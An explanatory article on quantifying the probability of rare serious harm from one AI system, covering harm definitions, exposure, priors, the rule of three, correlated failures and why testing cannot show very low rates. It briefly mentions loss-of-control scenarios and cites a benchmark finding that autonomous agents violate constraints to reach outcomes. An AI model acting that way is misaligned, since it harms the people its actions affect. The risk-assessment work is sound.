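# Reporting the probability of rare serious harm from a single AI system

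## What a probability of harm from one system states

The probability of harm from an AI system is the chance that one particular system will cause a defined bad outcome. The system might be a chatbot, a self-driving car or a software agent with access to a company's payments. Serious harms include deaths and financial losses above a named sum. Engineers have long estimated such probabilities for nuclear reactors and dams. The European Union's AI Act applies the idea to AI by defining risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act leaves much of the assessment to the companies that build and use the systems, and that the European Commission has published no specific method for the calculation.

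For the most serious harms, a developer or auditor has few or no past cases to count. Gasiola and colleagues mention the use of an AI system to create a bioweapon, an event so rare or so far in the future that nobody can measure its probability directly. Even listing the possible harms is hard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes the systematic identification of harms with no historical precedent among the field's unsolved problems. Someone must still decide whether to release the system, and that decision implies some view of how likely the harm is.

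### Five things to fix first

"The chance of serious harm is one in a thousand" has no definite meaning on its own. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate the problem with a weather forecast of a 40 percent chance of rain. The forecast may mean that rain fell on 40 percent of similar days in the past, that rain will fall for about 40 percent of the day, which makes some rain nearly certain, or that rain is certain but will fall over only 40 percent of the region.

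A stated probability of harm from an AI system is unambiguous once it specifies the harm, the version of the system and its safeguards, the exposure, the time span, and whether the figure is the total risk or only the risk the system adds to what would exist without it.

The definition of harm must specify how severe the harm is and who suffers it. "Any unauthorised payment" and "a loss above one million dollars to one customer" can differ in probability by orders of magnitude. The definition can also miss harm that builds up slowly. One social media post may affect a user's mental health only very slightly, so the probability of harm per post looks negligible even when the total effect of many posts is not.

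*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, uses the term "configured system" for a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. Adding a payment tool or removing an approval step creates a different system, and evidence about the old one may not hold for the new one. The paper also separates inherent risk, which ignores safeguards, from residual risk, which counts only the safeguards that someone has tested. A low probability of harm may be accurate for residual risk but far too low for inherent risk.

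Exposure is the amount of use over which the harm could occur, counted in conversations, miles or agent runs. The time span is usually a year, which is the example given in *Definition of Risk*, a TU Delft textbook chapter for engineers. When use grows, the same time span covers more exposure. A yearly figure calculated for ten million conversations is therefore out of date once the system handles a hundred million, even if the software hasn't changed.

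A probability of harm can also refer to either total risk or the risk the system adds. A model that anyone can download may explain how to write malicious code, but its release adds little danger if cheap tools elsewhere already do the same. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this point and says that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) usually favors added risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. It recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks.

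Choosing the baseline is difficult. It could include the company's own earlier models, or only its competitors' models. If it also includes systems that competitors will probably release soon, each company can use the recklessness it expects of others to excuse its own. The test in one developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is whether the harm was already achievable without frontier AI, using, for example, tools available in 2021. A fixed date helps because, if the baseline moves up with every release, each new model can look harmless compared with the last, however much the total risk has grown. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in each scenario without language models and then with them, but notes that this does not carry over to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.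 Those scenarios have no baseline without AI, so the added risk is the whole risk.

### From a rate per use to a yearly chance

Write p for the rate per use, meaning the chance of the harm in one unit of exposure, and m for the number of uses in a year. A single use passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent and p stays the same, all m of them pass without harm with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of at least one harm in the year is therefore

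1 − (1 − p)^m.

Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has the same one in ten million chance of causing a serious harm. The chance of at least one harm in a year is 9.5 percent if the chatbot has one million conversations, 63 percent if it has ten million, and 99.995 percent if it has a hundred million. In the last case, the expected number of harms is ten.

A company that reports the probability of harm per conversation and a critic who reports it per year may agree on every fact. The choice of unit still matters if a low figure leads to lighter regulation. Gasiola and colleagues call picking whichever interpretation suits the provider "risk hacking".

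The formula assumes that uses are independent, which can be badly wrong for software. One faulty update may harm a thousand people in an afternoon. The expected number of harms is m × p whether or not uses are independent, but the chance of at least one harm depends on whether they are. At the same average rate, clustered harms leave more years with none and make the bad years much worse.

### Failure, harm and severity

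A failure is not yet a harm. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from one decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

Here F is a failure of the system, H is harm, A is the degree of automation on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is the size of the loss. P(F) is the chance that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm, given how much the system does without human approval. The last factor is the average loss when harm occurs. Tests of the model mostly help estimate P(F), while P(H | F, A) depends on the controls around the model.

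Srivastava (2026) gives an invented example in which measuring only the failure rate would miss a large drop in expected loss. An agent fails in 4 percent of sessions, 80 percent of the failures cause harm, and the harm averages 60 units, so the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.80 × 60 = 1.92 units per session. The operator then adds a check on a separate server that blocks transactions over a limit. The agent still fails in 4 percent of sessions, but only 1 percent of the failures cause harm. The average harm rises to 70 units because the harms that get past the check are the larger ones. The expected loss falls to 0.04 × 0.01 × 70 = 0.028 units per session.

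The identity is sound under its assumptions but easy to misuse. Srivastava and Sah apply it to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012 after a faulty software deployment reactivated old code. They set the chance of harm given failure at 0.9 and the maximum exposure at $500 million, and infer that the chance of failure was about 0.98 per deployment. This inference is invalid because the formula describes an average over many deployments, and $440 million was the loss from one. A deployment with a one percent chance of failing could have led to the same loss.

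The original split also assumes that harm occurs only after a failure. Srivastava's later paper drops this assumption and adds two other routes to harm. A system may do what its designers intended and still hurt someone, for instance by applying a harmful policy. A person may also misuse the system, and the probability of harm then depends on the chance of an attempt and the chance that the attempt gets past the safeguards. The rate of attempts will change because attackers respond to the system. A probability that covers only technical failures leaves out harm from these two routes.

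In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding paper of modern risk analysis, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected that multiplying probability by consequence equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They defined risk instead as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its damage. Arranged by severity, the triplets give a curve that shows the probability of damage at or above each level. "The chance of a loss above one million dollars" is one point on such a curve. This statement includes severity in the definition of the harm, so a small probability cannot cancel it out.

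The list of scenarios may be incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI involves events that nobody can yet conceive, and that a probability measure requires events that can be spelled out. Kaplan and Garrick answered a similar complaint about a reactor safety study by adding a category called "other" and assigning it a probability from the available evidence, including the fact that nothing in the category has happened so far. The total then includes an allowance for unlisted scenarios. For a new AI system, though, that evidence is thin, so the resulting number will depend mostly on what the assessor believed beforehand.

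### Frequency, belief, and belief about a frequency

"Probability" usually means either a frequency, the share of trials in which an event occurs, or a degree of belief, how confident someone is given what they know. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) sorts theories of probability by whether they attach it to groups or to individual cases. One of its examples is Barack Obama's remark that the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound was a "55/45 situation". There was no series of such raids from which to calculate a percentage, so the figure described the state of the evidence about whether bin Laden was there.

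The two uses can give very different answers for a harm that has never occurred. Gasiola and colleagues observe that a strict frequentist may put the probability at zero, while a Bayesian starts from a prior (a distribution of belief over the rate before seeing the system's own record) and arrives at a probability above zero. They add that the frequentist approach gives companies an incentive to collect little data, since a harm that nobody looks for will not be counted.

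Kaplan and Garrick thought that both schools were right but were talking about different things. They defined degrees of belief using a lottery, in which a person gives an event probability 0.632 if they are as confident of it as of drawing 632 or lower from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. They then combined the two ideas as "probability of frequency". The frequency is the rate at which a harm would occur over an imagined long run. Nobody knows this rate, so the assessor assigns degrees of belief to its possible values. If φ is the rate and p(φ) the distribution of belief, the probability of harm in the next use is the average rate, ∫ φ p(φ) dφ.

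The average rate alone does not determine the yearly chance of harm. Suppose an auditor is 90 percent sure that a chatbot causes one harm per billion conversations, and sees a 10 percent chance that a hidden defect makes it one per million. The average is almost exactly one in ten million, as in the earlier example, where ten million conversations gave a 63 percent chance of at least one harm. Here, the yearly chance is about 1 percent without the defect and nearly 100 percent with it. Weighted by the auditor's confidence in each case, these give an overall chance of 11 percent. A reader who sees only that figure cannot tell that the risk depends mainly on whether the defect exists. Kaplan and Garrick therefore wanted assessors to show the distribution of possible rates, for example by giving a rate that they are 90 percent confident the true rate does not exceed.

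They also made the strong claim that two rational people with identical evidence must reach identical probabilities. Dawid, by contrast, describes personal probability as depending on both the person who assigns it and the information that person has. The difference may hardly matter when the record is long, because evidence brings together the probabilities of people who started with different beliefs. But two competent auditors can read the same short record, free of harm, and still assign very different probabilities.

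### The reference class problem

Starting beliefs usually come from a group of comparable cases, called a reference class, but any single case belongs to many such classes. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a well-known puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid, including nine of the ten Boy Scouts and two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99 percent if he counts as an attendee, 10 percent as a scout and 33 percent as a Canadian. No figures exist for Canadian scouts because Alfred is the only one.

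Like Alfred, a new refund agent belongs to several classes, including AI agents that can move money, products from the same developer, versions of the same agent, and refund software of every kind. The rate of harm may differ between these classes. A narrower class contains systems more like the new agent, but fewer of them. The narrowest class, this version with these safeguards, contains one system and no harms.

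Interpreting probability as degree of belief does not remove the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects other interpretations of probability as well as the frequentist one. Someone assigning a degree of belief still has to decide which similarities count. It is sensible to name the class used and, where plausible classes give different figures, to report the figure from each. Gasiola and colleagues similarly recommend giving estimates under several interpretations of probability.

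Roth and Tolbert offer a partial solution for models that make predictions about many individuals. If two such models often disagree, one can examine the outcomes in the cases where they disagree, show that at least one model is wrong there, and correct it. This does not solve the problem of the single case. It also requires outcome data, which an assessor does not have for a harm that has not been observed.

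### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The standard account, Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), describes a forecaster who assigns a 30 percent chance of rain to many different days. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of those days in the long run. Checking this does not require knowing a "true" probability for any particular day. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. A forecaster who quoted the local average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated but would not help anyone tell a wet day from a dry one. Likewise, an auditor who gave every AI system the industry's average probability of harm would not help anyone tell a more dangerous system from a safer one.

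A single probability statement cannot be checked against a long-run frequency. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) notes that if a person gives a proposition a probability of 0.7 and it turns out false, that alone does not invalidate the assessment. But if the person gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 prove true, something is wrong. *The calibration question* (1984) accordingly treats calibration as a feature of an assessor's entire body of opinion, not of an opinion about one event.

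Suppose a system is claimed to have a one in a thousand chance of causing a death this year. A year without a death would be 99.9% likely if the claim is right, and still 95% likely if the real chance is one in twenty. A death would be good reason to distrust the claim but would not disprove it. Neither result could show that the claim was calibrated.

Checking the calibration of a forecaster or a method on rare harms requires an enormous record. If a perfectly calibrated method assigns a probability of one in a thousand to each of 1,000 unrelated systems, there is still a 37 percent chance that none of them causes the harm. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reports that an assessor whose beliefs obey the laws of probability always expects to be calibrated if the outcomes of all earlier events are known at each new assessment. Without that feedback, the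 assessor expects to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. That independence is doubtful for AI systems built on the same underlying model, because they can share its defects.

An assessor can realistically use scoring rules or simple counts to check forecasts only of more common events, such as minor harms or failures that a safeguard caught. Good results on these events are a reason to prefer one forecaster or method to another. The assumption that the same skill extends to a harm expected once in a million runs needs a separate argument.

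## What can be inferred when no serious harm has been recorded

A deployed system's own record is the most direct evidence about its rate of harm, but for serious harms that record is often empty. Doctors face the same problem. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks from monitored beds to ordinary wards. After six months, none of the 100 patients moved has had a cardiac arrest. The risk is probably low, but 100 patients are too few to show that it is zero. Likewise, no finite number of uses without serious harm can show that an AI system's risk is zero.

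### The rule of three

For n independent uses with the same rate per use p, the chance of a record without harm is (1 − p)^n, as before. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper confidence limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

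p ≈ 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the upper limit on the risk is 3/167, or 1.8 percent. The older agent causes such reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, so the new one could still be ten times as dangerous. If the two were equally dangerous, there would be a 78 percent chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

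*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula to surgeons who read reports of zero complications, if n is above 30. The formula also applies to AI tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates an upper limit of 0.57 percent from 520 prompts that produced no harmful output.

The 95 percent confidence level describes the procedure. If the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5 percent of records of that length would show no serious harm. This does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the limit, since calculating that probability requires a prior.

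The limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate, even a cautious one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give an example from Smith's family. A screening test for rare genetic disorders had given about 13,000 correct negative results when Smith's newborn daughter became the first child to test positive. Using the rule of three's limit as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder. Using the average rate from a prior that the three had worked out with medical experts gave 5.3 percent. The higher false-positive rate made the danger to the child look smaller. Similarly, when a developer compares a new AI system with an old one, using a cautiously high rate for the old system could make the added risk of the new one look small.

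### Updating a prior on a clean record

The usual prior for a rate between 0 and 1 is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) gives each rate p a weight proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

Bayes' theorem multiplies this by the chance of the observed record, which is (1 − p)^n when no harm has occurred. The product has the same form, with b + n in place of b. The posterior is therefore Beta(a, b + n), and its average rate is

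a / (a + b + n).

The prior works like an earlier record of a harms in a + b uses, to which the assessor adds n more uses without harm.

Laplace's uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate of harm from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n uses without harm, it gives an average rate of 1/(n + 2). Laplace used this prior to calculate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, given that it had risen every day for 5,000 years. He added that someone who understood why the sun rises would be far more confident. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0 and near 1. After n uses without harm, it gives an average rate of 0.5/(n + 1), about half of Laplace's.

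Statisticians call both priors "noninformative" because they are meant to have little influence on the result. The choice between them hardly matters with plenty of data, but Winkler and colleagues show that it matters a great deal when the count is zero. Under the uniform prior, there is a 95 percent probability that the contrast agent's rate is no higher than 1.8 percent. Other symmetric priors of the same family, Beta(a, a), can bring that upper limit as close to zero as one likes if a is small enough. All of these priors also assign a 50 percent probability to rates above 50 percent, which no radiologist would believe of a contrast agent. With a prior based on the older agent's known rate, the upper limit is 0.11 percent.

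### One record and three answers

In an invented example, a company runs a health-advice assistant and defines a serious harm as a death or lasting injury caused by following its advice. Auditors check 200,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no such harm. The company expects 5 million conversations next year.

By the rule of three, the upper limit is 3/200,000, or 1.5 harms per 100,000 conversations. At 5 million conversations a year, that is 75 harms a year. This is the highest yearly average that the audit does not rule out at the 95% level, not a forecast.

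The chance of at least one harm next year requires a prior. Averaged over the posterior, the chance of no harm in m further conversations is, with numbers this large, very nearly

((b + n) / (b + n + m))^a.

Here n is 200,000 and m is 5 million. The calculation for three priors is as follows.

- Under the uniform prior, the chance of no harm is 200,001/5,200,001 = 0.038, so the chance of at least one is about 96 percent.
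- Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of no harm is the square root of almost the same fraction, 0.196. The chance of at least one is about 80 percent.
- Under Beta(0.5, 10 million), which an assessor might hold if comparable systems had caused very few harms, the chance of no harm is the square root of 10.2/15.2, or 0.819. The chance of at least one is about 18 percent.

| Prior | Average rate after the audit | Expected harms next year | Chance of at least one |
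|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 200,000 | 25 | 96% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 in 400,000 | 12.5 | 80% |
| Beta(0.5, 10 million) | 1 in 20.4 million | 0.25 | 18% |

The same clean record supports all three figures. Under the third prior, the audit lowered the chance of a harm in 5 million conversations only from 18.4 percent to 18.1 percent.

The priors behind the two higher figures are unrealistic. The chance of a clean audit was 1 in 200,001 under the uniform prior and about 1 in 800 under the Jeffreys prior. But a more believable prior can also lead to a high figure. Suppose a critic starts from Beta(1, 200,000), which has a mean of about one harm per 200,000 conversations and implies a 50 percent chance of a clean audit. After the audit, the critic would still put the chance of at least one harm next year at 93 percent. Under the third prior, the chance of a clean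 audit was 99 percent, only about twice the critic's, so the audit is weak evidence for choosing between 18 percent and 93 percent.

A much longer record would narrow the gap. With a uniform prior, the company would need 95 million conversations without serious harm, 19 times next year's volume, to report a 95 percent chance of no serious harm next year.

### Harms that the audit misses

These calculations assume that the auditors would have recognized any serious harm, which is doubtful for a health assistant. A user may follow bad advice, fall ill a week later and never return to the conversation, so the transcript looks harmless.

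If the auditors detect a share d of harms, the chance that a conversation leads to a recorded harm is d × p. The rule of three then limits d × p to 3/n, and the limit on the true rate is

p ≈ 3/(d × n).

The effective sample size is proportional to the share of harms the auditors detect. If they catch half of all harms, 200,000 conversations count as 100,000, and the upper limit doubles to 3 per 100,000, or 150 harms a year. If they catch one in ten, the upper limit is 750 harms a year. With half of harms detected, the chance of at least one harm next year rises from 96 to 98 percent under the uniform prior and from 80 to 86 percent under the Jeffreys prior. It barely changes under the third prior, because that estimate hardly depended on the audit.

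A record of no serious harm gives no information about d, the probability that auditors flag a harmful conversation they review, because they could find nothing either when the system is safe or when they miss the harm. The company could estimate d by secretly adding known harmful conversations to the sample and counting how many the auditors flag. However, planted conversations may be easier to spot than real ones, and they don't help with harms that leave no trace in the text.

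*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) finds that comparisons between models depend on what counts as a failure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1 percent of outputs. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse in 14.1 percent of outputs, far more often than GPT-OSS.

Logs with too little detail create a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail either by braking needlessly or by failing to brake. They show that a log that records failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. It can also be hard to tell whether a failure occurred, because when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone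 has to work out what would have happened without braking. Their method does not account for errors in that judgment, so the real uncertainty is larger than their results suggest.

### Uses that are not independent

The rule of three also assumes independent uses, but software failures often cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022) list several reasons in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Inputs that trigger a fault tend to resemble one another and arrive together, a first failure can corrupt the program's internal state, and conditions can become steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather.

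An earlier paper by the same pair, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), uses a simple model of clustering with two parameters. One is the failure rate x. The other, λ, is the chance that a failure follows immediately after another failure. The chance of n uses without failure is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1).

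If λ equals x, a failure has no effect on the next use, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, the system either fails every time or never fails, and the chance of a clean record is 1 − x regardless of its length. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 0.9999 probability of passing every test, however many were run.

Most real systems will lie between these extremes. Suppose that λ is 0.9 for the health assistant, so that harms come in runs of ten on average, perhaps because a faulty update gives many users the same wrong dosage. The audit's upper limit on how often runs begin is still 1.5 per 100,000 conversations. But because each run contains ten harms on average, the limit on the rate of harm is ten times higher, at 15 per 100,000 conversations, or 750 harms a year. The 200,000 conversations provide only as much information as 20,000 independent ones.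 An audit that samples scattered conversations may not show the clustering, even though it will still affect next year's users.

λ is usually unknown, so Salako and Zhao let the assessor hold some doubt about independence and calculate the lowest confidence consistent with that doubt. In one example, the assessor gives a 5 percent chance that failures cluster and a 5 percent chance that they alternate with successes more than independence would predict. As clean tests accumulate, confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 rises, peaks, and eventually falls towards zero. It falls because a very long clean record is improbable for a system whose failures are independent and whose failure rate is above zero, while a system with strongly clustered failures can easily produce one. Clean results may also mean that the tests were too easy or that the checker was missing failures.

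The result is less alarming than it sounds because it relies on a worst-case prior and on a belief that the failure rate cannot be exactly zero. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the problem shrinks considerably when the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults. This is reasonable for a small program that shuts down a reactor but hard to justify for a large language model. In some scenarios in their follow-up paper, a few failures give more confidence than none, because isolated failures are evidence that failures do not cluster and that someone would notice them.

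### A new model or new users

A record describes one version of a system and the people who used it. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier driving. On that view, if the company had updated its assistant after the first 150,000 audited conversations, only the remaining 50,000 would count. The upper limit would be 6 per 100,000, or 300 harms a year.

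Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no bound on how much worse the new fault might be. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure, though few engineers would discard all the earlier evidence after a small repair. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) offers a middle course for self-driving cars, in which the old record can reduce the amount of new evidence required if an assessor has good reason to believe that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old. The paper's example is a car whose record comes from autumn and winter and which will now drive in spring and summer. The argument depends on how well that belief is supported, and an AI developer who retrains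 a model may have little support for it.

A change in users can raise the upper limit on yearly harms even if the model stays the same. Suppose that serious harm is possible only in conversations about urgent symptoms, and that these made up 1 percent of the audit. The audit then includes 2,000 relevant conversations, which gives an upper limit of 1.5 harms per 1,000 of these conversations. If their share of all conversations stays at 1 percent, the yearly limit is 75 harms, as before. If a hospital begins sending its patients to the assistant and the share rises to 5 percent, the limit becomes 375 for the same total number of conversations.

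### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

A longer audit would eventually help for the health assistant, but some systems need rates of serious harm so low that no feasible test is long enough to confirm them. Two papers from the early 1990s argued this about software that controls aircraft, trains and power plants.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour flight must be at most one in a billion, which implies an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it first fails would take about 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Estimating the failure rate well would take longer, because a single failure gives only a rough estimate.

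One possible shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In data from one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would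 require as much testing as the original problem does. The same difficulty arises when one AI model is used to check another, especially if both come from the same underlying model.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second to 1.32 years for one input a day, and to 16 days for one a month. Few real-time systems receive inputs so rarely, and someone must also check whether each answer was right.

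Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. They assumed a constant failure rate and a prior that gives equal weight to every possible rate. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run without failure therefore has a 50 percent chance of lasting as long again. For a 50 percent chance that it will run a billion hours without failure, we must already have seen it do so for a billion hours. Under the uniform prior, the health assistant likewise has a 50 percent chance of at least one harm in its next 200,000 conversations.

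A stronger prior reduces the testing needed only because it assumes most of the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor must believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the assessor must give it a 46 percent chance before the test. A development method's good track record does not justify such a belief either. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known, its chance of succeeding in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8 percent.

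### Replies and later work

In a 2011 newsletter article, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini thought that the argument still held but that the limits on what testing could show had moved. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt was now often whether testers could trust the simulator and the program that checks the results. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected supporters who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the money available for testing and the confidence required.

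Developers can accumulate test hours quickly by running many copies of an AI model at once. A million copies would log 10 billion hours in about 14 months. But simulated conversations are evidence about real use only to the extent that they resemble what real users would say, and testing with real users exposes them to the risk that the test is meant to measure.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, some engineers wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults altogether, because they thought the numbers encouraged self-deception. Others cited the 1993 argument to defend aviation rules that certify software on good practice without measuring its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both positions, because good practice does not guarantee a low failure rate, and without probabilities there is no clear way to compare the assurance that different practices give. *The Utility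 and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, even though the standard acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

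The most developed technical reply is conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao trace to work by Bishop and colleagues in 2011. The assessor states only the beliefs the evidence can justify, and the method finds the least favorable prior consistent with them. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that the health assistant's rate is at most 1 in 10 million, and wants to claim it is below 1 in a million. The least favorable prior puts 90 percent of the probability at exactly 1 in 10 million and the other 10 percent just above 1 in a million. An audit of 200,000 conversations has a 98 percent chance of being clean at the lower rate and an 82 percent chance at the higher one. A clean audit would raise confidence in the claim from 90 to 91.5 percent. After 5 million clean and independent conversations, confidence would be 99.9 percent.

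This avoids the arbitrary choice between Laplace and Jeffreys, but the assessor still has to justify the initial 90 percent. Very low rates also remain hard to demonstrate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies such methods to self-driving cars and warns that demonstrating very low rates may still require infeasible amounts of driving without failure.

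In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need an extremely low failure rate. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had performed in tests. A plant that needed a lower rate had to add separate protection.

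## Choosing a prior and allowing for a faulty argument

In the health-assistant example, the chance of at least one serious harm next year was 18, 80 or 96 percent, depending on the prior, and the clean audit gave little evidence about which figure was right. An assessor in that position has to justify the prior with evidence from outside the record, such as comparable systems, earlier versions of the same system or near misses.

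### Rates from comparable systems

Suppose that four older health assistants have together handled 50 million conversations and caused five known serious harms, or one per 10 million. Because a beta prior works like an earlier record, the assessor can enter these counts as Beta(5, 50 million). After the clean audit of 200,000 conversations, this prior gives a 38 percent chance of at least one harm in next year's 5 million conversations. If the older systems are only loosely comparable, the assessor can shrink both numbers in proportion, for instance to Beta(0.5, 5 million). This keeps the average rate the same but gives the new system's record ten times as much weight relative to the prior.

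A count of known harms is probably too low. If the four companies learned of only one harm in five, the true count is 25, and the chance of a harm next year rises from 38 to 91 percent. Companies also withdraw systems that hurt people, so the systems left for comparison may make the class look safer than it is. A new AI model may have abilities that no member of the class had. If it can order medicines and the older assistants could only talk, their record contains no evidence about wrong orders.

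Zhao and colleagues suggest a different use of a reference class for self-driving cars. An assessor can estimate what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks proved free of safety faults after long use, then lower that fraction somewhat because the data may be poor. The assessor uses the lowered fraction as their confidence that the new system meets its target. Few AI models have stayed in use unchanged for long enough to provide the data for such an estimate.

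*CENTRY* (2026) proposes monitoring AI risk by assigning separate priors to the dataset, the hardware and the model before deployment, then updating them on the system's behavior. This is useful when the parts have their own track records, but it can mislead when the danger comes from combining parts, as when a developer connects a harmless chatbot to a reliable payment tool.

### Pooling earlier versions

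A hierarchical model treats each version's rate of harm as a draw from a distribution that all the versions share. Data on one version then help to estimate the others. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, pool related subjects in this way, such as programming in Python and in C++. The same structure can pool versions. Each version's rate of harm has the prior

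Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν),

where μ is the average rate across versions and ν measures how closely the versions resemble one another. A large ν pulls every version towards the average. A small ν lets each version's own data decide.

The choice of ν can matter more than the audit. Suppose that earlier versions of the health assistant averaged one harm per million conversations, and that the new version has passed its audit of 200,000 conversations. The chance of at least one harm next year is then 25 percent if ν is 100,000, 81 percent if ν is 1 million, and 99 percent if ν is 100 million. A small ν means that versions differ widely, with most nearly harmless and a few very dangerous. A clean audit then suggests that the new version is one of the nearly harmless ones. Data from dozens of versions would be enough to estimate how much they differ, but with three or four versions and hardly any harms,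 ν is mostly a guess.

Pooling also assumes that, as far as anyone can tell beforehand, the new version is another draw from the same distribution. Developers change models deliberately, but it is hard to predict whether a change will make a model more or less safe. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehavior fell in five families and rose in four, so an assessor could not have safely assumed that a newer model would misbehave less.

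Agents that remember earlier tasks pose a further problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that every task starts in a fresh session, and they exclude agents whose later tasks depend on such memory.

### Near misses

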